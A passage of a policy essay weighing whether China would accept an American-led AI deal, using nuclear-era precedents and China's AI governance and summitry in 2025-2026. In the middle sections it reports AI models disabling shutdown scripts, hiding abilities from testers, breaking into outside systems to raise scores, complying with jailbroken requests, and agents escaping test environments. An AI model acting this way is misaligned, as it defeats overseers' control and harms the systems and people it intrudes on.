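| Agreed Framework, 1994: United States to North Korea | Two reactors, fuel oil and better relations | A freeze, then dismantling | An American attack | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb in 2006 |

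### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had nine of them. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority to run every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, inspect the rest, and promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its know-how, but only after the system of control was working.

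This offer was in one way more generous than the later deal, because the leader would eventually have given up the weapon too, but the Soviet Union still turned it down.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI. They find a "hidden U.S. veto" in the order of the plan's steps. The Soviet Union would first have had to open its resources to a survey, after which the United States could have withdrawn having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said Moscow had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

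The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse, a ban under which countries would destroy their bombs within three months. The United States refused to disarm first because it relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

Stalin would probably have rejected the Baruch Plan even with a fairer order of steps. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Carnegie Endowment adds that Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly.

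Inspections were another obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Inspectors could have identified targets for American bombers, and openness itself might have weakened the regime.

Stalin is also the closest nuclear equivalent to a leader who is indifferent to catastrophic AI risk. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he didn't appear to fear either the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so he must have known about the danger. He thought he could catch up, or offset the American bomb with larger conventional forces.

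Supporters of a later deal can reasonably reply that Baruch made his offer too early, while the Soviet Union still expected to catch up. It did so in August 1949, when it tested its first bomb. Aschenbrenner would wait to offer a deal until China had lost hope of catching up.

But the American government of the 1940s badly overestimated its nuclear lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A later president could misjudge the lead in AI in the same way and make the offer while China still had a good chance of catching up.

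The monopoly also gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control in late 1945 after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. After the plan failed, the United States remained the only nuclear power for more than two and a half years. Several generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. President Truman did neither, because the public was tired of war, officials were confident in their lead, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe.

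We can learn little from this one failure about how a rival would respond to a sincere offer. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several reasons was enough to make the plan fail, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The failure is better evidence that a leader who wants the weapon, and isn't afraid of it, will not be satisfied with a share of its peaceful benefits.

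### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of December 1953 asked for much less than Baruch's plan. It called for an international agency to store and distribute nuclear material, without the powers of ownership and punishment that Baruch had wanted. The United States also began offering reactors, training and materials directly to friendly countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Within a year it had made agreements with more than two dozen countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

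Most of these countries had little to lose by accepting. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, for example, had no nuclear programmes to give up. The Soviet Union, the one real rival, kept its bombs and built more, as did the United States. The American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office.

Atoms for Peace was also partly a move against the Soviet Union. American officials feared that Moscow would soon offer nuclear help to developing countries and win a propaganda victory. The programme is therefore a good precedent for the first part of Amodei's plan, in which benefits attract a wide group of countries to the coalition, but a poor one for the last part, in which the main adversary gives up competing.

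Even the countries that accepted didn't always keep their promises. Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it, which India agreed to use only for peaceful purposes. In 1970 Washington warned that it would not count any nuclear explosive as peaceful, according to the State Department cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

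Fear of nuclear weapons evidently did not stop India from testing one. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1972 that India's strongest incentive to test might be the status of a nuclear power, though they also mentioned domestic politics and worries about China and Pakistan. They thought the risk of losing foreign help weighed against a test, but that risk did not prevent one. The declassified assessments are in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

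The punishment was also weak. Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union, which wanted good relations with India, replaced them. The United States had treated the Indian programme as a low priority before the test. A coalition that shared AI with China would be similarly tempted to overlook violations whenever it had more urgent business with Beijing.

India is the worst case, though, and the Arms Control Association argues successes were more common. It says the safeguards and habits that began with Atoms for Peace helped detect and stop diversions to military use in Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil. It also sees the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a refined version of Eisenhower's bargain.

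### Why did countries give up the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, but required them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, but almost every other country eventually did.

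That is an impressive record for a deal that openly favors some countries over others. But technology was only one reason countries joined, and often not the main one.

Many of the countries most able to build a bomb had a nuclear protector. West Germany and Japan relied on the United States, while Poland and East Germany were tied to the Soviet Union. Arms Control Today credits these relationships with encouraging other countries to rely on the superpowers for security rather than on their own arsenals. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, so Washington could threaten to withdraw it when it found them working towards a bomb. Washington has no such leverage over China, because the United States, which would be making the offer, is also China's most likely attacker.

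Many other countries couldn't afford a bomb or had no use for one, so they gave up very little by promising not to build one. China would give up far more by promising not to build frontier AI.

Some countries were mainly afraid of their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil worried about each other's nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's sites. Because each feared the weapon only in the other's hands, both had a reason to accept shared limits, but neither would have had much reason to accept them alone.

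A more general fear of nuclear war also played a part. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Mexico led an effort to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, which produced a regional treaty in 1967. This kind of fear is the closest parallel to fear of catastrophic AI risk.

Governments usually have several motives at once, so nobody can say exactly how many countries would have joined without this last fear. Probably most would have. Protection and cost alone explain much of the membership, and both can motivate a leader who isn't worried about nuclear war. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a government can accept limits on a weapon it doesn't fear. But China lacks most of the motives that replaced fear.

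American protection didn't always stop allies from building their own bombs, either. Britain tested one in 1952 and France in 1960. It is hard to see why China, a rising power and an American adversary, would leave a decisive weapon to the United States when two declining powers allied with it would not.

### China's own decisions

China has already faced a version of this choice. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help it develop modern weapons, but by China's account, Moscow cancelled the agreement in 1959. This was China's first experience of depending on a stronger country for a decisive technology.

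Four years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, but China hadn't yet tested a nuclear weapon. That August a Chinese envoy told the American ambassador in Warsaw that the treaty would consolidate the nuclear powers' monopoly while "binding hands of peace-loving countries", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*.

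The test ban offered China almost no incentive to sign, so we can't infer from its refusal how it would have responded to a generous offer. The case is better evidence about isolation, which Amodei relied on in his 2024 essay. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American officials expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to get as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing. More than a hundred countries did sign, and although France also stayed out, China was about as isolated on the issue as Amodei could want. It still tested a bomb 14 months after the three powers signed.

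China was also very poor. In October 1963 its foreign minister, Chen Yi, answered Soviet taunts that a country without enough trousers for its people had no business building nuclear weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China* reported his reply: "Even if China has to go without trousers, it must have modern weapons."

In *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), issued on the day of the test, 16 October, the Chinese government said it could not stand idle in the face of American nuclear threats and presented the bomb as a defence against "nuclear blackmail". It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for every country to destroy them. Like Gromyko's plan, this would have required the leading nuclear powers to disarm too. The proposal may have been propaganda, since neither superpower was going to agree, but it is consistent with China objecting more to one-sided limits than to limits in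 general.

China rejected nuclear limits that would have stopped it from becoming a nuclear power, and accepted limits only after it had built an arsenal. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Because it had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, it joined as a recognised nuclear power and kept its whole arsenal. It stopped testing in July 1996. Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing* reports the official explanation that, after more than 30 years of effort, China had built an effective force for its own defence.

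This makes Aschenbrenner's comparison rather awkward, because in the original nonproliferation regime China belonged to the group that kept the weapon.

A bargain closer to the nuclear one would put China and the United States on the same side. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, host Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the two countries jointly restrict powerful open-weight models and supply safer AI to everyone else. His guest, McGuire, is as sceptical of Beijing as he was before the May summit, and says that China sees arms control as something the Americans did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. Even so, Mallaby's bargain would be much easier for China to accept than the later deal, because China wouldn't have to give up frontier development.

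### The deal with North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework is the case that looks most like the later deal. The United States was far stronger, North Korea had lost its Soviet patron, and Washington had considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site that summer. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern reactors, which would be less useful for making bombs, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. It also promised better relations and assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

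North Korea's leaders signed because they wanted energy, recognition and protection from an American attack, not because they were afraid of nuclear weapons going wrong. The deal kept their plutonium programme frozen, under inspection, for eight years.

The deal then collapsed. The reactors were years behind schedule, and Congress had never liked paying for it. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to the bomb, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

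Each side could accuse the other of cheating first or failing to deliver. Eight years was still a valuable delay, and a similar delay in Chinese frontier development might be all that an American government needed. But North Korea had a tiny economy and was far weaker than the United States. If benefits and pressure couldn't hold it to a deal for a decade, they would probably be less effective with China.

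### Has a great power ever accepted second place?

In February 1946, before Baruch made his offer, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers considered in *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations* how Moscow would respond to the American atomic monopoly. He could find no example in history of a powerful country voluntarily accepting such inferiority. He expected the Soviet Union to break the monopoly as soon as it could, and thought this should neither surprise nor offend Americans.

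Eighty years later, his claim still looks mostly right. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built the bomb. West Germany and Japan could have built it and didn't, but they had lost a world war, been occupied by the winners and then become their allies. Falling two years behind in AI is unlikely to put China in that position.

The best counterexample, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, predates nuclear weapons. Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, at a time when battleships were widely thought to decide wars at sea. But Japan kept a large fleet close to home, and the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The deal left Japan inferior overall but fairly secure in its own waters. Japan renounced the treaty in 1934 and was free of its limits by the end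 of 1936. Aschenbrenner cites the treaty in a footnote as an example of unstable disarmament.

China, too, has lived for decades with far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, because even a small arsenal can deter an attack if the weapons that survive could destroy enough of the attacker's cities. So great powers sometimes accept having less of a decisive weapon than a rival, at least for a while, if what they keep is enough to protect them. But this history has no comparable case of an undefeated great power agreeing to have none while its rival kept the weapon.

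### How far does the comparison hold?

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make a deal either harder or easier.

Sharing AI's peaceful uses without its military ones is harder than doing so with nuclear technology. India showed that separating the two was difficult even with reactors, but a power station is at least recognisably different from a bomb. A model that designs medicines may also help to design a bioweapon, and the same data centre can train models for either purpose. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that a superintelligence project would still be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI because it would need enormous dedicated infrastructure. It adds that restricting superintelligence wouldn't disrupt the economy, which doesn't yet depend on it. The argument is plausible for a separate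 government project, but less so if companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving the models they already sell.

An AI accident could also harm everyone, including the country that caused it. By contrast, a government that built a nuclear bomb could keep it locked up and mostly had to worry about other people's bombs. Even so, the fear of losing control of a weapon led enemies to cooperate to some extent. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire mentions that the United States quietly worked with the Russians on devices that stop a stolen weapon from being armed, because both wanted to keep their weapons out of the wrong hands.

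Loss of control is a much bigger part of the danger with AI than with nuclear weapons, so governments that feared their own AI systems might reach agreement more easily than the nuclear record suggests. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI accidents are harder to picture than a nuclear explosion. The greater risk of losing control is also no reason to expect a deal with an indifferent China, because Beijing would first have to believe in the danger.

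Finally, the leader in AI would probably keep advancing. Additional nuclear weapons add much less to a country's security once it can be sure of retaliating, which is why China could stop well short of the American total. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this in AI. If there isn't one, a small amount of frontier AI would not be enough for China in the way a small arsenal was, and China would fall further behind each year under the deal.

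## What has China's conduct since 2025 shown?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the CCP's intentions. Much more evidence is available now. Chinese leaders have warned about losing control of AI, regulators have described how it might happen, and Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have met three times in 2026 with AI on the agenda.

At least three explanations could fit this record. Beijing might be indifferent to catastrophic AI risk. It might be concerned, but more afraid of falling behind. Or it might talk about safety for tactical reasons, such as calming relations with Washington or impressing other countries. A government doing this could also be indifferent to the risk, but it would give many of the same speeches as a government that was worried about it.

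Each explanation leads us to expect something slightly different:

| Explanation | What officials would say | What they would do at home | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Little about catastrophe | Regulate fraud, political content and other present harms | Nothing |
| Concern outweighed by rivalry | A lot, including to Chinese audiences | Take precautions that hardly slow development | Little, unless America gave up the same |
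| Tactical talk | A lot, mostly to foreigners | Little that costs anything | Nothing without a reward |

### Speeches

At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The quotation appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, chose statements that make China look cooperative, so its list isn't a fair sample. But MIRI gives its sources, and the speakers include China's top leaders.

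In July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In Washington in September, he repeated that AI should always be under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

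These speeches are evidence against indifference only if Xi meant them, and China also used the Shanghai conference to win international support. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, and a responsible tone probably helped. The China Media Project, which doubts Beijing's sincerity, argues that China's leaders see AI primarily as a way to raise the country's global standing. It would rather judge them by the safety failures they have left unresolved.

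The Communist Party could also use "human control" to describe its own control. Official documents are better evidence because they are more specific about what might go wrong.

### Frameworks and rules

TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In the first version, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the second, it added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an expert commentary on the regulator's website said that the second version's new principle on preventing loss of control was meant to protect human survival.

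TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further, saying that AI was already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, possibly beyond what people could predict or control. It described models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke into real outside systems to get better test scores. TC260 also wants countries to work out shared rules for catastrophic AI risk.

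Western safety researchers share these worries, which have little to do with censorship or fraud. Regulators indifferent to catastrophe would have had no obvious reason to write them down in such detail. This is fairly strong evidence that the regulators are not indifferent, but weaker evidence about the Politburo.

The framework also contains plenty of evidence of rivalry. In one sentence, the committee gives development and safety equal weight but calls innovation the first priority. It counts export controls as an AI safety risk, complaining that "individual countries" use them to cut off chip and software supplies.

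The committee released the third version on 14 September, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. The timing was probably routine, although the date and the full English translation could make the release look like a message to the Americans. The committee had published the earlier versions in September of previous years, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that it released this one at the opening of a national cybersecurity week.

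None of this forces Chinese companies to do much. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 framework was not binding, though it might preview future standards and regulations. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the change created no new obligations for developers. The most relevant rules so far are the guidelines on AI agents that regulators issued in May 2026. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over what agents decide.

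State bodies' attention to catastrophic risk has also fluctuated. In April 2024 a government think tank, CAICT, launched a safety benchmark that included tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an update a year later reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT widened the benchmark again in February 2026 to include frontier risks. Companies can now register their models for CAICT's assessments and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

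CAICT has also ranked the risks, and it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The ranking fits best with real but moderate concern. CAICT would probably have ranked the risk higher if it were only feigning concern for a foreign audience, and might have left it out if it were indifferent.

### What do Chinese developers do?

The best evidence for indifference comes from the companies. Anthropic points out that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. None had published results on whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

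Anthropic also cites a test by CAISI, the American government's testing body. CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for making a model ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models it was compared with complied with 8%.

Both figures are worrying but have limits. The first counts publications, so it misses any tests that companies kept private. The second describes one model from May 2025 under one kind of attack. More recent evidence is mixed. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models did. A month later, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

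Some developers outside China also have weak safeguards. In 2025 Concordia AI tested models from 15 developers around the world, including Google. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards, according to its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The comparison with "US models" therefore makes some American companies' safeguards look stronger than they are.

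Chinese companies have also made promises they were slow to keep. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed domestic safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment found very similar to international ones. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. It adds that compliance was patchy everywhere, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic commitments.

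By autumn 2026 some companies were doing more about safety. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi's offensive cyber abilities had been curbed. Concordia AI is a well-connected Chinese organisation, and the China Media Project warns foreigners not to let such groups mesmerise them. But several of Concordia's findings about Chinese models are unflattering, which makes the favourable ones easier to believe.

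The Chinese government can make companies obey when it cares enough, as its censorship rules show, but it hasn't made them publish tests for biological weapons risks. This suggests that catastrophic risk isn't among its top priorities, though companies' behaviour doesn't always reflect Beijing's views. Beijing may be indifferent, or it may be concerned but unwilling to burden companies that are trying to catch up. Washington would also look rather indifferent by the same standard.

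### Three meetings in 2026

The meetings between Trump and Xi are better evidence about what China will agree to while it is behind.

| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A plan for talks between the two governments | Both governments |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in separate texts |
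| Shenzhen, 19 November | An understanding that humans stay involved in major military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

After the May visit (Fudan University, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan for talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

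Bessent told CNBC that the discussions with China were possible "because we are in the lead" (Clawdbytes, 2026). This is close to the theory behind the later deal. But by July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying the opposite, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing. Each side had an obvious reason to portray the other as anxious.

Bessent's theory also has a problem with timing. The American lead has changed little since 2023, so it can't easily explain why Beijing at first rebuffed the Biden administration on AI safety, then held talks, and by November 2024 Xi had agreed with Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The lead's visibility may matter more than its size, since Anthropic had revealed Mythos Preview only a month before the Beijing summit.

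### Comparing the two texts

The White House published its version of the September agreement as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own a day later. The news site ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The passages are almost identical. Both create a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government said it would take place in November.

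The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government evidently didn't feel bound to use the term. The difference in wording matters little for policy, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The two countries hadn't opened talks about limiting superintelligence, though a reader of the American text could easily think they had.

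Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which events would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Either government could therefore stay silent about an embarrassing accident without plainly breaking its word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

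The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would bear more directly on the development of frontier AI than anything else in the talks. But a country can learn how to test its models without agreeing to withhold any that fail.

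The Shenzhen understanding could restrict how armies use AI, but how much depends on which of Bessent's descriptions is right. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second version would allow a drone swarm to choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the attack. Beijing could probably accept that version without giving up much that it wants, since the Chinese military has been looking to buy AI that controls drone swarms.

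### What did China give up?

So far, China has agreed to talk, to report some incidents and perhaps to keep people in charge of major military operations, as has the United States. Neither country has agreed to slow down, to limit the size of its models or to stop any kind of AI research, so nothing they have agreed to is close to the later deal.

Agreements that require so little of China are consistent with all three explanations. A concerned government would want an incident channel, but so would an indifferent one worried about American AI agents breaking into its computers, or a tactical one that wanted a successful summit. There is some evidence for the tactical explanation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the earlier official AI talks mostly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks,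 while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The September summit also produced a proposal for mutual tariff cuts, which Beijing may have cared about more than the AI agreements.

The talks survived American pressure. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, but Beijing went ahead with the meeting and apparently with the military understanding. Tighter controls don't seem to prevent modest cooperation on safety, which is mildly reassuring for supporters of an entente strategy. Jeffrey Ding worries that controls undermine cooperation, and he could still be right about more ambitious efforts. If Beijing had hoped that friendly talk about safety would win it better chips, it was disappointed, since restrictions on chips more powerful than the H200 had also stayed in place.

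China's reaction to Amodei's September proposal for an American slowdown is more revealing. He called for slower and more tightly regulated frontier development, including cooperation with China. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help America.

This response is strange for a country that is behind. Whether China feared AI or only wanted to catch up, it should have been pleased to hear an American company talk of slowing down. Beijing most likely suspected that the Americans would use safety as an excuse to hold China back. The episode is therefore better evidence of distrust than of indifference. It also suggests that Beijing would be suspicious of a later deal under which China alone would leave the frontier.

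Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that their unfinished business concerns tariff cuts and a tariff truce. A much larger AI agreement there looks unlikely.

### Did Mythos change minds in Beijing?

Mythos helped put AI safety back on the agenda between the two countries, according to ChinaTalk. But a model that good at hacking gives Beijing reason both to be careful with AI and to want a similar model of its own, so Mythos could have pushed it in either direction.

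The timing of Chinese model releases doesn't settle this. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described how GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 followed in July. Large models take months to build, so developers had probably started on both before Mythos appeared in April, even though the releases look like a response to it. Official interest in loss of control was also growing before Mythos. TC260 described the scenario in 2024, and CAICT widened its tests two months before Mythos appeared.

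The clearest direct response came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. On 13 September he wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. Fear of what American models could do to China could easily make it race harder, because the natural remedies are better defences and better Chinese models.

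The security incidents of 2026 gave more reason for caution, because the agents acted in ways nobody intended. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and in July escaped OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed the environment in which British government researchers were testing it, so Beijing could no longer treat loss of control as a purely American problem.

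TC260 included escapes like these in its September framework. It also admitted that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish, and that developers can't fix every copy afterwards. If the framework were purely tactical, TC260 would probably have criticised only the closed American models.

But the incidents also gave Chinese companies something to advertise. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. This supports Chinese developers' existing argument that open-weight models help defenders.

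So Chinese views seem to have moved towards both caution and catching up. Regulators write more about loss of control and some companies take more care over releases, but nobody in authority has proposed building less capable models. Concern outweighed by rivalry best explains the whole record. Tactical talk explains some of the diplomacy, but it explains less well the moderate, rather technical documents that include criticism of Chinese models too. It now looks unlikely that the whole government is indifferent.

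### What if Beijing became more afraid?

This judgement could go out of date quickly, because Beijing has suddenly reversed major policies before. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of a huge industry, and in December 2022 it dropped its zero-Covid policy after defending it for almost three years. It could also impose strict limits on China's AI companies within months if it thought those companies threatened its rule.

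An accident inside China would be the most likely cause. If a Chinese agent broke into a Chinese bank or power company, officials couldn't blame the Americans, and they would have to consider whether their own labs were part of the danger. They might then want limits that applied to both countries.

Beijing could also become less cautious, either because China had drawn level with America and feared losing its position, or because it decided it was too far behind to take precautions. CAICT's tests narrowed in the year after 2024, when Chinese companies were working hard to catch up, and the wider tests may not last.

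Another speech by Xi would be weak evidence of any such change, but a new law might be stronger. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official in charge of AI, said in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, and Chinese experts have been writing drafts. Concordia AI reports that one Chinese scholar has urged giving the authorities the power to pause AI development. If Beijing created that power and used it to pause work on a leading Chinese model, it would be making a real sacrifice for safety, and foreigners would have much better reason to think it was afraid.

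## If China would accept a deal later, why not seek one now?

Supporters of an entente strategy expect China to be more willing to accept a deal by the time one is offered, perhaps because it fears losing the race, wants a share of the benefits or has grown more afraid of AI. But China is already behind, its companies already want American chips, and its regulators already write about loss of control. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. If these motives could produce an agreement in 2028, they might produce one now.

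An agreement made now would have to differ from one made later, though. While China is only four to nine months behind, it has too good a chance of catching up to agree to leave the frontier to America, but it might accept limits on both countries. America therefore has to choose between seeking mutual limits soon and hoping for one-sided limits in a few years.

### The case for waiting

In the earlier model, China is more willing to accept a deal when it has less hope of catching up, and a longer American lead would lower that hope. Anthropic argues that more computing power lets a lab run more experiments and find better methods, and that a lab's models increasingly help build their successors. If so, and if America keeps its advantage in chips, its lead should grow, and each year of waiting should improve the terms it can get.

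Anthropic thinks close competition also makes governments reluctant to regulate, because they fear falling behind. A government that won't restrain its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation about mutual restraint.

Waiting also gives negotiators more evidence of AI's risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. An American negotiator in 2026 can tell Beijing about agents that escaped their test environments, instead of relying only on arguments as in 2023.

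Inspectors also need time, because the technology for monitoring what happens inside data centres would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

These were good reasons not to sign a deal in 2023, but most of them are weaker reasons to wait until 2028. Amodei now thinks safety researchers can learn a great deal from current models. The monitoring technology will take a year or two to develop once somebody funds it, so waiting without funding it doesn't help. The argument about leverage still favours waiting, but it depends on the lead growing, and the lead has changed little since 2023.

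### What waiting costs

AI could become dangerous before America has the lead it hopes to bargain from. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. That period ends in September 2027, but Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a median estimate of late 2028 for when AI will take over all AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). These dates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, America would spend the most dangerous period waiting for a better bargaining position.

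The lead may also never become large enough. ChinAI questions Anthropic's assumption that everything will be decided in a window of about two years, and notes that Amodei published a version of the same two-scenario argument in January 2025. A government that keeps expecting a decisive lead soon will always have a reason to put off the offer. The plans don't seem to include a date when America should stop waiting and negotiate from whatever position it has.

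An all-out American race to AGI could persuade Beijing to join it, creating the rival the race is meant to defeat. According to Kyle Chan, Beijing isn't aiming at AGI now, but Tegmark predicts in *The Hopium Wars* that China would copy the American strategy.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further and argues that the case for racing is self-defeating. It accepts the assumptions behind that case and reasons from two of them.

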